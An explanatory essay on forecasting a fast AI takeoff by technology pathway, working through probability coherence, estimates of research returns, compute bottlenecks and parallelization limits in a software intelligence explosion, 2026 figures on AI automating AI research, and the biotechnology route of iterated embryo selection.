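# Forecasting AI takeoff by technology pathway and combining expert probabilities

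## What does it mean to split a takeoff forecast by technology?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff counts as fast if it lasts months or a few years. Many forecasters expect AI systems to produce much of this improvement themselves by designing better AI systems. If that compresses years of progress into months or less, it is usually called an intelligence explosion. A forecaster can give one probability for takeoff as a whole, or a separate probability for each technology whose improvement might drive it: software, computer hardware, biotechnology or nanotechnology.

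The argument behind most of these forecasts comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1959 and named it in 1965, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the argument needs this design step to repeat, which Good left implicit. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each should be better at AI research than its maker. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth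 century. He was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later set the argument out as premises, so that an opponent could see which one to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will exist before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++.

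Good's argument gives much less support to any particular speed. Chalmers allowed "soon after" to mean "within decades", which would not count as a fast takeoff. Ord applies the term recursive self-improvement (AI contributing to better AI) even to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider that very unlikely now, because computing power is limited and training a new leading model takes about three months. Good's argument does not cover such facts about particular technologies. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

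### The four technologies

Software covers AI algorithms, training data and code. Hardware covers the quality and number of chips. Biotechnology could, for example, make human researchers more intelligent, and they would then build better AI. Nanotechnology, here meaning manufacturing with atomic precision, might produce far denser computers. "Takeoff" should remain a wider term than "intelligence explosion" because of the biotechnology case, where enhanced people do the research and AI is not improving itself, at least at first.

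Nobody has established that this is the right list. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks together with their users, very close interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list four almost entirely different routes: scaling up, new paradigms in AI, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. They say these are not mutually exclusive and may run in parallel. Davidson and colleagues use three feedback loops (software, chip technology and chip production) and call the choice of three "natural but somewhat arbitrary".

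### Three readings of "a software takeoff"

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a software takeoff at 25%. She might have any of three events in mind.

She might mean that takeoff happens and that software improvements alone *would suffice* to produce it. Davidson and colleagues define a software intelligence explosion this way. So do Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several AI companies. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describes an explosion "through software advances alone". On this reading, pathways overlap. If better software and better chips would each have been enough in the same world, that world counts towards both probabilities.

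She might instead mean that if takeoff happened, software improvements would have been *needed* for it. This meaning also produces overlaps. Davidson and colleagues describe a "full-stack" explosion in which AI has to improve software, chip technology and chip production together. All three are needed and none suffices alone, so the same takeoff counts three times, once for each technology. Forecasts under the two meanings can differ greatly. Someone could be 95% sure that any takeoff would need better software and still think a takeoff from software alone improbable.

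Or she might mean that software would be the *main cause*, the technology that contributed most. A takeoff has at most one main cause, so it counts only once. Of the three readings, only this one makes the categories mutually exclusive. If there is also a category for everything else, their probabilities add up to the total probability of takeoff.

Making the categories exclusive requires deciding how to measure contributions and where one technology stops. Figures from Genewein and colleagues show that these decisions can change which technology ranks first. They estimate the recent growth of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, from three yearly factors: about 1.5 from better hardware per dollar, 2.5 from higher spending on hardware, and 3 from more efficient algorithms. Because the factors multiply, it is natural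 to compare them by their logarithms. On that measure, algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, spending for 38% and better hardware for 17%. Software is therefore the main cause if "hardware" means only better chips, but hardware is the main cause, at 55%, if it also includes buying more chips. These figures describe ordinary progress, and a takeoff might look quite different, but the same problem would arise. For example, an atomically precise chip factory could count as hardware or as nanotechnology, and the forecaster needs to say which before she gives a number.

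### One forecast, worked through

This table uses invented figures to show one person's probabilities that a fast takeoff happens before some agreed date. It splits them first by the main cause of the takeoff, then by whether each technology alone would have been enough to cause it.

| Technology | Main cause of takeoff | Would suffice for takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 25% | 30% |
| Hardware | 10% | 20% |
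| Biotechnology | 1% | 2% |
| Nanotechnology | 1% | 2% |
| Other | 3% | (not asked) |
| Sum | 40% | 54% |

The main-cause column adds up to 40%, her probability of takeoff. The other column adds up to 54%, which isn't the probability of any event, because the column can count the same takeoff more than once. Both columns can still describe the same beliefs. Suppose that whichever listed technology is the main cause would also have been enough by itself. Suppose also that in the 25 percentage points where software is the main cause, hardware would have been enough in 10, biotechnology in another 1 and nanotechnology in another 1, and that in the 10 points where hardware is the main cause, software would have been enough in 5. Software is then enough in 25 + 5 = 30 points and hardware in 10 + 10 = 20. At least one of the four technologies is enough in 37 points, and the sum of 54 counts 17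 of those twice.

Leaving aside the 3 points under "other", software is "needed" only where nothing else would have caused a takeoff, which is 25 − 12 = 13 points. So this forecaster could truthfully answer 25%, 30% or 13% when asked for the chance of a software takeoff, all from the same beliefs.

The "other" row is a catch-all for any cause not named in the list, including technologies nobody has thought of and takeoffs in which no single technology contributed most. Without it, the categories would be mutually exclusive but incomplete, and they would add up to 37%.

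A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. One rule is that exclusive and exhaustive parts sum to the whole, so a forecaster who gave the main-cause column and then put takeoff at 30% would have to revise something. Another is that a part can't be more probable than the whole, so no figure in the "would suffice" column can exceed 40%. Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, as they might be if a forecaster gave every row 0.1% and the total 0.5%.

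When events can overlap, the probability that at least one of them happens is smaller than the sum. For two events the rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

In the example, the probability that software and hardware would both suffice is 15%, so the probability that at least one of them would is 30 + 20 − 15 = 35%. If events are independent, meaning that learning whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that at least one happens is one minus the product of the probabilities that each doesn't. For all four technologies, that would be 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.98), or about 46%. This is more than the 40% she gives to takeoff from any cause, so she cannot coherently treat the four events as independent.

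Vinge used the "at least one" idea informally, taking the existence of several routes as a further reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive. This is sound to the extent that one route can succeed where another fails. But Vinge also noted that three of his four routes depend largely on better computer hardware, so those three might have failed together if hardware had stalled.

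The last rule concerns conditional probability, the probability of one event on the supposition that another happens. To find it, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of the event supposed:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The forecaster's probability that software is the main cause, given that takeoff happens, is 25/40, or 62.5%. Two people who agree completely can seem to disagree if one gives this conditional probability and the other gives the joint probability of 25%.

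Published figures often carry conditions like these. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. They assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work, and they set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The three numbers add up to 195% because more than one loop can be strong enough at once. For software and chip technology together they give about 75%, and for all three loops about 90%. They call the numbers very rough. None of them is the probability that a takeoff will happen, which would also require probabilities for full automation and for the human obstacles.

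Conditional probabilities can also split a forecast into steps in a sequence. The physicist Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, writes the probability of the Singularity (the older name for roughly the same event as takeoff) as p(C) = p(C|B) p(B|A) p(A). Here A is human-level AI within a hundred years, B is an intermediate step, C is the Singularity, and the vertical bar means "given". The probabilities multiply because every step must happen, so the result shrinks with each one. Pathways are alternatives, so their probabilities add on the main-cause reading. A careful forecast might well do both, with a chain of steps inside each pathway.

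### Combining pathways and combining people

The discussion so far has been about one person's beliefs. Once she has given her main-cause probabilities, the total follows by arithmetic.

Combining several people's forecasts is a different operation. Suppose a second forecaster puts takeoff at 10%. We can't add his 10% to her 40%, because both are estimates of the same probability. A simple average gives 25%, and an average that gives her twice his weight gives 30%. The rules in the previous section don't determine which average to use. That depends on things like how much each forecaster knows and how much of their evidence is shared.

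An organiser can easily split a forecast by technology and combine experts' probabilities at the same time without meaning to. For example, they might ask machine-learning researchers for the software probability and chip engineers for the hardware probability, then add the two. The sum looks like a total across pathways, but it mixes different people's beliefs and may not match the total that any of them would give. If the researchers estimated the probability that software would suffice for takeoff, while the engineers estimated the probability that hardware would be its main cause, the sum would have no clear meaning.

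### What a split might be good for

People who prefer a forecast in parts can point to three possible benefits, and each is a claim that needs testing.

Splitting a forecast by technology can show where people disagree. Two people might both give a total of 40%, one expecting takeoff to come almost entirely from better algorithms and the other from a long build-up of chip factories. If they compared only their totals, they would think they agreed. But the most important disagreements may not be about technology. The table in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, on Issa Rice's wiki, separates well-known positions by other features, such as whether the world changes greatly before AI reaches a critical level and whether a single project can get massively ahead. Two people could agree on every probability in the split forecast and still disagree about those features.

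A split might also help in choosing what to monitor. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report, among other things, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI systems, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how much shortages of computing power or data slow research. Those indicators suit a takeoff through software. Someone worried about chip production would look at factory construction and robotics, and perhaps at different countries. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely begin in the United States, while a full-stack one would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states heavily. Still, an observer could draw up both lists without assigning a probability to either pathway. The probabilities help only if attention or money is limited and the estimates are good enough to direct it, which is doubtful for an estimate of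 1%.

The remaining claim is that splitting the forecast makes the total more accurate. A forecaster may know a lot about chip supply or algorithms but have no direct intuition about takeoff, so asking about each part might draw on knowledge that a single question would miss. But each of the five estimates can be wrong, and the choice of which technologies to list may itself change the answers. There are no past takeoffs to check against, so evidence for or against this claim has to come from forecasts of other things.

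## How could software and computer hardware drive a takeoff?

The forecaster in the worked example gave hardware a single row. Davidson and colleagues split hardware in two, because designing a better chip and manufacturing more chips are very different jobs. Including software, there are three feedback loops. In each, AI takes over work that people now do, the work improves an input to AI development, and the better AI that results does the next round of work. The loops differ in which jobs AI has to take over, how long a round takes, and how far the input could grow before it neared physical limits.

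| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delays | Room to increase effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All research at companies that design chips or chip-making equipment, such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print a stock of new chips | About 6 orders of magnitude |
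| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build new factories | About 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 12 would mean a trillion times as much effective compute. Software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. The total is 12 for software alone, 18 with better chips, and 23 with more chips as well. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would allow about nine more orders of magnitude.

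Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. They reach the software figure by comparing AI training with human learning. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 arithmetic operations to train, and a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, then AI has five orders of magnitude to gain before it learns as efficiently as a person. The other seven are for learning more efficiently than a brain, and are largely guesswork. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, lists possible sources of these gains, such as better training data (a factor of 3 to 300) and freedom from the brain's physical constraints (a factor of 3 to 100). It puts the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,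 reports that the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026, which is a little under three orders of magnitude in seven years.

The chip-technology figure is also partly speculative. Only two of its six orders of magnitude could come from the current way of making chips. The other four would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for an irreversible step of computation.

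The software loop would probably start first. AI companies can generate their own training data on software research and watch their own staff do it, and the work is entirely virtual. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on through apprenticeship, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robotics, which has improved more slowly than other parts of AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the loops to start in that order, and they expect each one to keep running once it has started.

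This ordering allows quite different histories. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to speed up progress. Chip production then starts an explosion in which AI progress first continues at about its 2020–2024 pace and eventually doubles in months or less. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly for about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and the hardware loops drive progress later. A forecaster has to decide whether the gradual scenario counts as a fast takeoff, since its quick phase might come long after AI first matched human experts.

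### When does a loop speed up?

Replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers would suddenly speed up progress. Progress might then slow down again, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Whether it does depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

To see why r = 1 is the threshold, hold the number of chips fixed and suppose that AI does all the research. Suppose also that the research workforce is proportional to software efficiency, so that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. One doubling of efficiency requires 1/r doublings of cumulative research, which means that cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each new doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the workforce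 doing that research is now twice as large. So

next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If the first doubling takes 6 months and r is 1.2, successive doublings take 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months. If r is 0.8, they take 6, 7.1 and 8.5 months. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 6 months. The starting figure is realistic because Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives about six months as the recent doubling time for the efficiency of large language models. That is midway between an estimate of eight months for training efficiency and one of about four months for the efficiency of running the models.

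At r = 1.2, each doubling takes slightly less time than the last, and the gains compound. After six doublings the doubling time is down to 3 months, and after twenty it is about a tenth of what it was. Taken literally, the sequence fits infinitely many doublings into 55 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and r must eventually fall as software runs out of room to improve. Forethought's simulation therefore lowers r a little with each doubling, until r reaches zero at the point where software can't improve further.

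The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast at that moment. Economists usually relax this with a model in which software efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = c L^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much the pace responds to extra researchers working at the same time, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In this model r = λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The worked example uses λ = 1. A smaller λ leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes both acceleration and slowdown gentler.

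Ord uses r for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, not for the ratio λ/β. When labour is proportional to A, his r equals 1 + λ − β. Both measures exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05. Published values of r are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

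Returns look better for hardware. Historically, each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, according to Davidson and colleagues. They expect fewer, though probably still more than one, when only the cognitive work doubles and laboratories and equipment do not. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives r = 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. However, each round of hardware improvement takes a long time. Even with excellent returns, a loop with a two-year construction time completes only one or two rounds in the "few years" that a fast takeoff allows, unless AI also finds much quicker ways to build.

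### How good are the estimates of r?

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise. They also produced its main numbers, by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency in three subfields of AI. They used the number of distinct authors publishing in each subfield as a stand-in for research labour. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fade.

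Counting authors could bias r in either direction. A narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. The miscount wouldn't matter if both groups grew at the same rate, but nobody knows whether they did. The rapid growth of computing power throughout the period is a more worrying problem. Some improvements help mainly at large scale, as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) did, so part of the apparent return to research may be a return to compute. Compute would be roughly fixed in a software explosion, so r would then be lower than history suggests. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

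Chan and colleagues use the averages from Ho and Whitfill's work, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to estimate how fast progress could become. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. This assumes full automation and no other bottleneck.

The 17 months depend heavily on λ, so two forecasters who agree on r can still disagree about whether the explosion is fast. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists normally assume λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. With the same r (about 1.39) and starting point, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 37 months if it is 0.6, the value Forethought uses. Forethought then halves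 that exponent to 0.3 to allow for the contribution of compute, and at that value the speed-up would take about six years.

Forethought's own median for r, 1.2, depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision from the research organisation Epoch AI. They double this to 2.8, because a more efficient training method also allows a more capable model, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy improvements that come from working at new, larger scales of hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because they expect returns to get worse by 2030, which leaves 1.2. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about 58% of the distribution above 1. Without the first doubling, the same later steps would give a result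 well below 1.

### Could a shortage of compute stop it?

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers grows rapidly while the number of chips stays about the same. This may not matter much if careful thought can replace experiments, but otherwise the extra researchers will have to wait for results.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other in research. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits what research can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, a software explosion requires only high enough returns to research. If σ is below 1,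 improvements must get easier to find as software gets better, to the point that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

They then tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by shifting strongly towards compute, the two are probably easy to swap. The data have 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The simplest version of the model gives σ = 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

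A second version, which counts only experiments near the scale of the largest models, gives the opposite answer. These experiments require more compute as the models grow. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, a value that is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. This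 is a bigger problem for the second version, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

Even if labour and compute are complements, the ceiling on how much extra researchers could speed up software progress may be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, considers a case of mild complementarity (σ of about 0.83) in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress about 30 times. The result is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, at σ = 0.83, but falls to 4 at 0.67 and 2 at 0.5. A thirtyfold speed-up would be dramatic even if it later faded, while a doubling probably wouldn't produce a takeoff in months.

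One reason to doubt the lowest ceilings is that compute per researcher has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because the compute they require grew along with the models. The disagreement then depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might make this more reliable, but they leave the question open.

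### Working in parallel and waiting in line

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate starts from the roughly 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day. Chan and colleagues divide that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems use on research tasks that run for up to a working day.

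Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models greatly overstate how much such large numbers of researchers can speed up progress. In these models, however low λ is, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps can't begin until others end. AI research has the same constraint, because some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. A million researchers also have to combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work.

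Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at a given time. Better tools for coordination and simulation can raise this limit. If it rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation can lift the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. He thinks automated research will still probably lead to a technological explosion, but that we can't use past growth rates to predict when.

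New copies of an AI researcher could start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. The limit on how many researchers can usefully work together might therefore jump when AI replaces people. But copies of one model currently tend to make the same mistakes, which is a serious disadvantage. Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

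In Forethought's simple economic model, making researchers faster speeds up software progress more than increasing their number by the same factor. Forethought considers replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress about 2.8 times as fast, while making each researcher 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together, the two changes provide 900 times as much labour and make progress about 15 times as fast.

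Ord points out that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas each turn of a feedback loop takes time, called the generation time. If this can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many turns fit into any period, so progress can't become infinite as it does in the r = 1.2 example. Progress can still accelerate, but only if each turn brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. In the example, the doubling time falls to 3 months, about the length of a training run, after a little over two years. From then on, each run would have to produce more than one doubling, or the runs would have to get shorter.

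Ord finds it quite plausible that generation times stop falling while each generation brings a similar percentage gain. Capabilities would then grow exponentially at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over, grow exponentially again at a faster machine speed, and finally plateau. The takeoff could still be very fast, because capabilities might double many times in a year during the machine-speed phase.

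The speed of a takeoff would depend on which feedback loop drives it. Some loops take seconds to complete, such as an AI system rewriting the "scaffold", the software that gives a model tools and instructions. But Ord expects these quick improvements to run out if the model itself stays the same. Developing better training methods takes months. He estimates that it would take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips.

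Forethought's earlier paper describes a way to shorten the middle group. More efficient algorithms let developers train a model of a given ability with less computing power, and so in less time. But efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make models more capable. When Davidson and Houlden added this tradeoff to their simulation, their main conclusion still held.

### A forecast for software

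Forethought has published what is probably the most explicit forecast for the software pathway. It estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from software and compute together. Both probabilities are conditional on AI having fully automated AI research, compute staying fixed, and no company or government slowing things down.

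To get these numbers, Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial speed-up in software progress ranged from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The value of r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, and the distance to the limits of software ranged from 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates. The unrounded results were 57% and 18%.

The feedback loop seems to contribute surprisingly little to these probabilities. The estimates assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to move six times as fast as before. Under their distribution, the chance that the *initial* speed-up exceeds six is about 60%. Fitting ten years into one requires a factor of twenty, which has a chance of about 17%. A forecaster could therefore get almost the same two numbers by assuming that progress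 jumps when AI takes over and then stays at its new speed for a year. In the median case, the loop is weak at first, with each doubling taking only about 3% less time than the last. Some simulations accelerate strongly, but others slow down, and for these two thresholds the effects nearly cancel.

This moves much of the disagreement from r to the initial speed-up, where the evidence is thin. One source is a survey of five AI researchers. Their estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a typical estimate of 5, or 10 for software alone. Even here, asking about each source of speed-up separately raised the typical estimate to 14, or 28 for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than most of their evidence suggests, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by then.

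Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites, expect a software explosion to end much sooner. They doubt that it would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so on their view software alone would add roughly a year of progress at the recent rate before stalling.

### How strong is the software loop in 2026?

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Google says its staff use AI in almost all coding work. These are the companies' own measurements, and they measure the use of AI rather than the speed of progress.

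Some arithmetic shows why the two can differ so much. Suppose that AI did 26% of all research work instantly and that the other 74% took as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90% to increase it tenfold. Real research doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, because people rearrange their work around whatever AI has made easier, and AI may do tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. But the tasks left to people can still limit the overall pace, and some of those tasks are important. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

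*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a formal model by treating research tasks as complements. Better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. When tasks are complements, the first improvement can advance research only to a limited extent while people still have to do some of them. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it shows when AI labour can replace human labour, but a compute bottleneck could still limit progress.

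Cunningham and colleagues offer the most direct estimate of whether the present loop is strong enough for AI to keep accelerating its own progress with human labour and compute held fixed. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

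They take the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to it. For the product to reach 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, tripling efficiency multiplies research effort by about 1.9, short of the required 3. The product is therefore about 0.6, so the loop adds to progress but can't yet sustain acceleration by itself.

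The inputs to this calculation are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If we use that figure and keep the other inputs the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the present 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold.

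The 9% is no more reliable, because it comes from people's reports of their own productivity. The reported gains are 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and about 4 times at Anthropic. These reports cover the part of research that people do, and are weaker evidence of how much research as a whole has sped up. Cunningham and colleagues think the size of the gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

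Crossing this threshold might bring only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI may be much better at improving some parts of its own software than others, especially where it can check results easily. If the code that runs calculations on chips already achieves half of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and further progress then depends on parts where AI helps less. AI might also become superb at optimising algorithms while its other abilities improve no faster than before. That would meet the criterion for a software explosion without producing AI that far exceeds people in all areas, so a forecaster might not want to count it as a takeoff.

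Companies could settle part of this by publishing how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers.

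## What part could biotechnology and nanotechnology play?

Software and chips are already part of feedback loops, though people still do much of the work. Because biotechnology and nanotechnology are not, a forecaster has to specify what role either would play in a takeoff before giving it a probability.

Biotechnology or nanotechnology could play one of three roles in a takeoff. It could *drive* the feedback loop, as biotechnology would if it produced better researchers who then improved both biotechnology and AI. It could provide a better *material base* for computing while software or chip research drove the loop. Or it could be a *product* of a takeoff already under way, if only far more capable AI could invent it. In a forecast split by main cause, only a driver clearly needs its own category. A material base may belong under hardware, and a product would arrive too late to have started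 the takeoff.

| Technology | As a driver | As a material base | As a product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embryo selection | Possible, but each round takes over 20 years | No | Possible, but enhanced people would have little to add |
| Brain emulation | Possible, and fast if computers are plentiful | No | Plausible |
| Living neurons | Unlikely | Possible, but neurons are slow | Possible |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Only if it comes before highly capable AI | Its strongest role | Plausible |

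### Selecting embryos over many generations

Iterated embryo selection would breed human cells for many generations in a laboratory before anyone was born. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a web tool that models routes to advanced AI, calls it a "low-tech path to relatively extreme genetic enhancement". The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect embryonic stem cells from at least four donors, and perhaps hundreds, and read the relevant parts of their DNA. Between them, the donors must carry all the genetic variants wanted in the child.
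2. Turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm.
3. Fertilise the eggs in a dish. Each egg or sperm carries a random half of its parent's genes, so the results differ.
4. Read the relevant genes of each fertilised egg.
5. Keep those with the most wanted variants, and turn them into new eggs and sperm for another round.

After enough rounds, doctors would implant an embryo in the usual way. Doing the rounds in a laboratory would save the 16 to 18 years that each generation otherwise needs to reach sexual maturity.

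Repeated selection matters because chance alone almost never brings many wanted variants together. Suppose two parents each carry one copy of the same ten wanted variants, and each variant is inherited independently. An egg has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten, and an embryo has about a one in a million chance of getting all ten from both parents. A clinic couldn't search through a million embryos, but it could pick the best of a few dozen and start the next round from there.

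This requires in vitro fertilisation, which dates from 1978, genetic testing of embryos, which dates from 1990, and a way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which is still missing. In 2008 the Hinxton Group, a panel of independent experts, predicted that scientists would manage this last step between 2013 and 2018, but by the end of 2018 nobody had grown a usable human egg that way. Selecting for intelligence would also be harder than selecting for eye colour, because thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each only slightly. Scores estimated from people alive today may not hold for combinations of variants that nobody has ever had.

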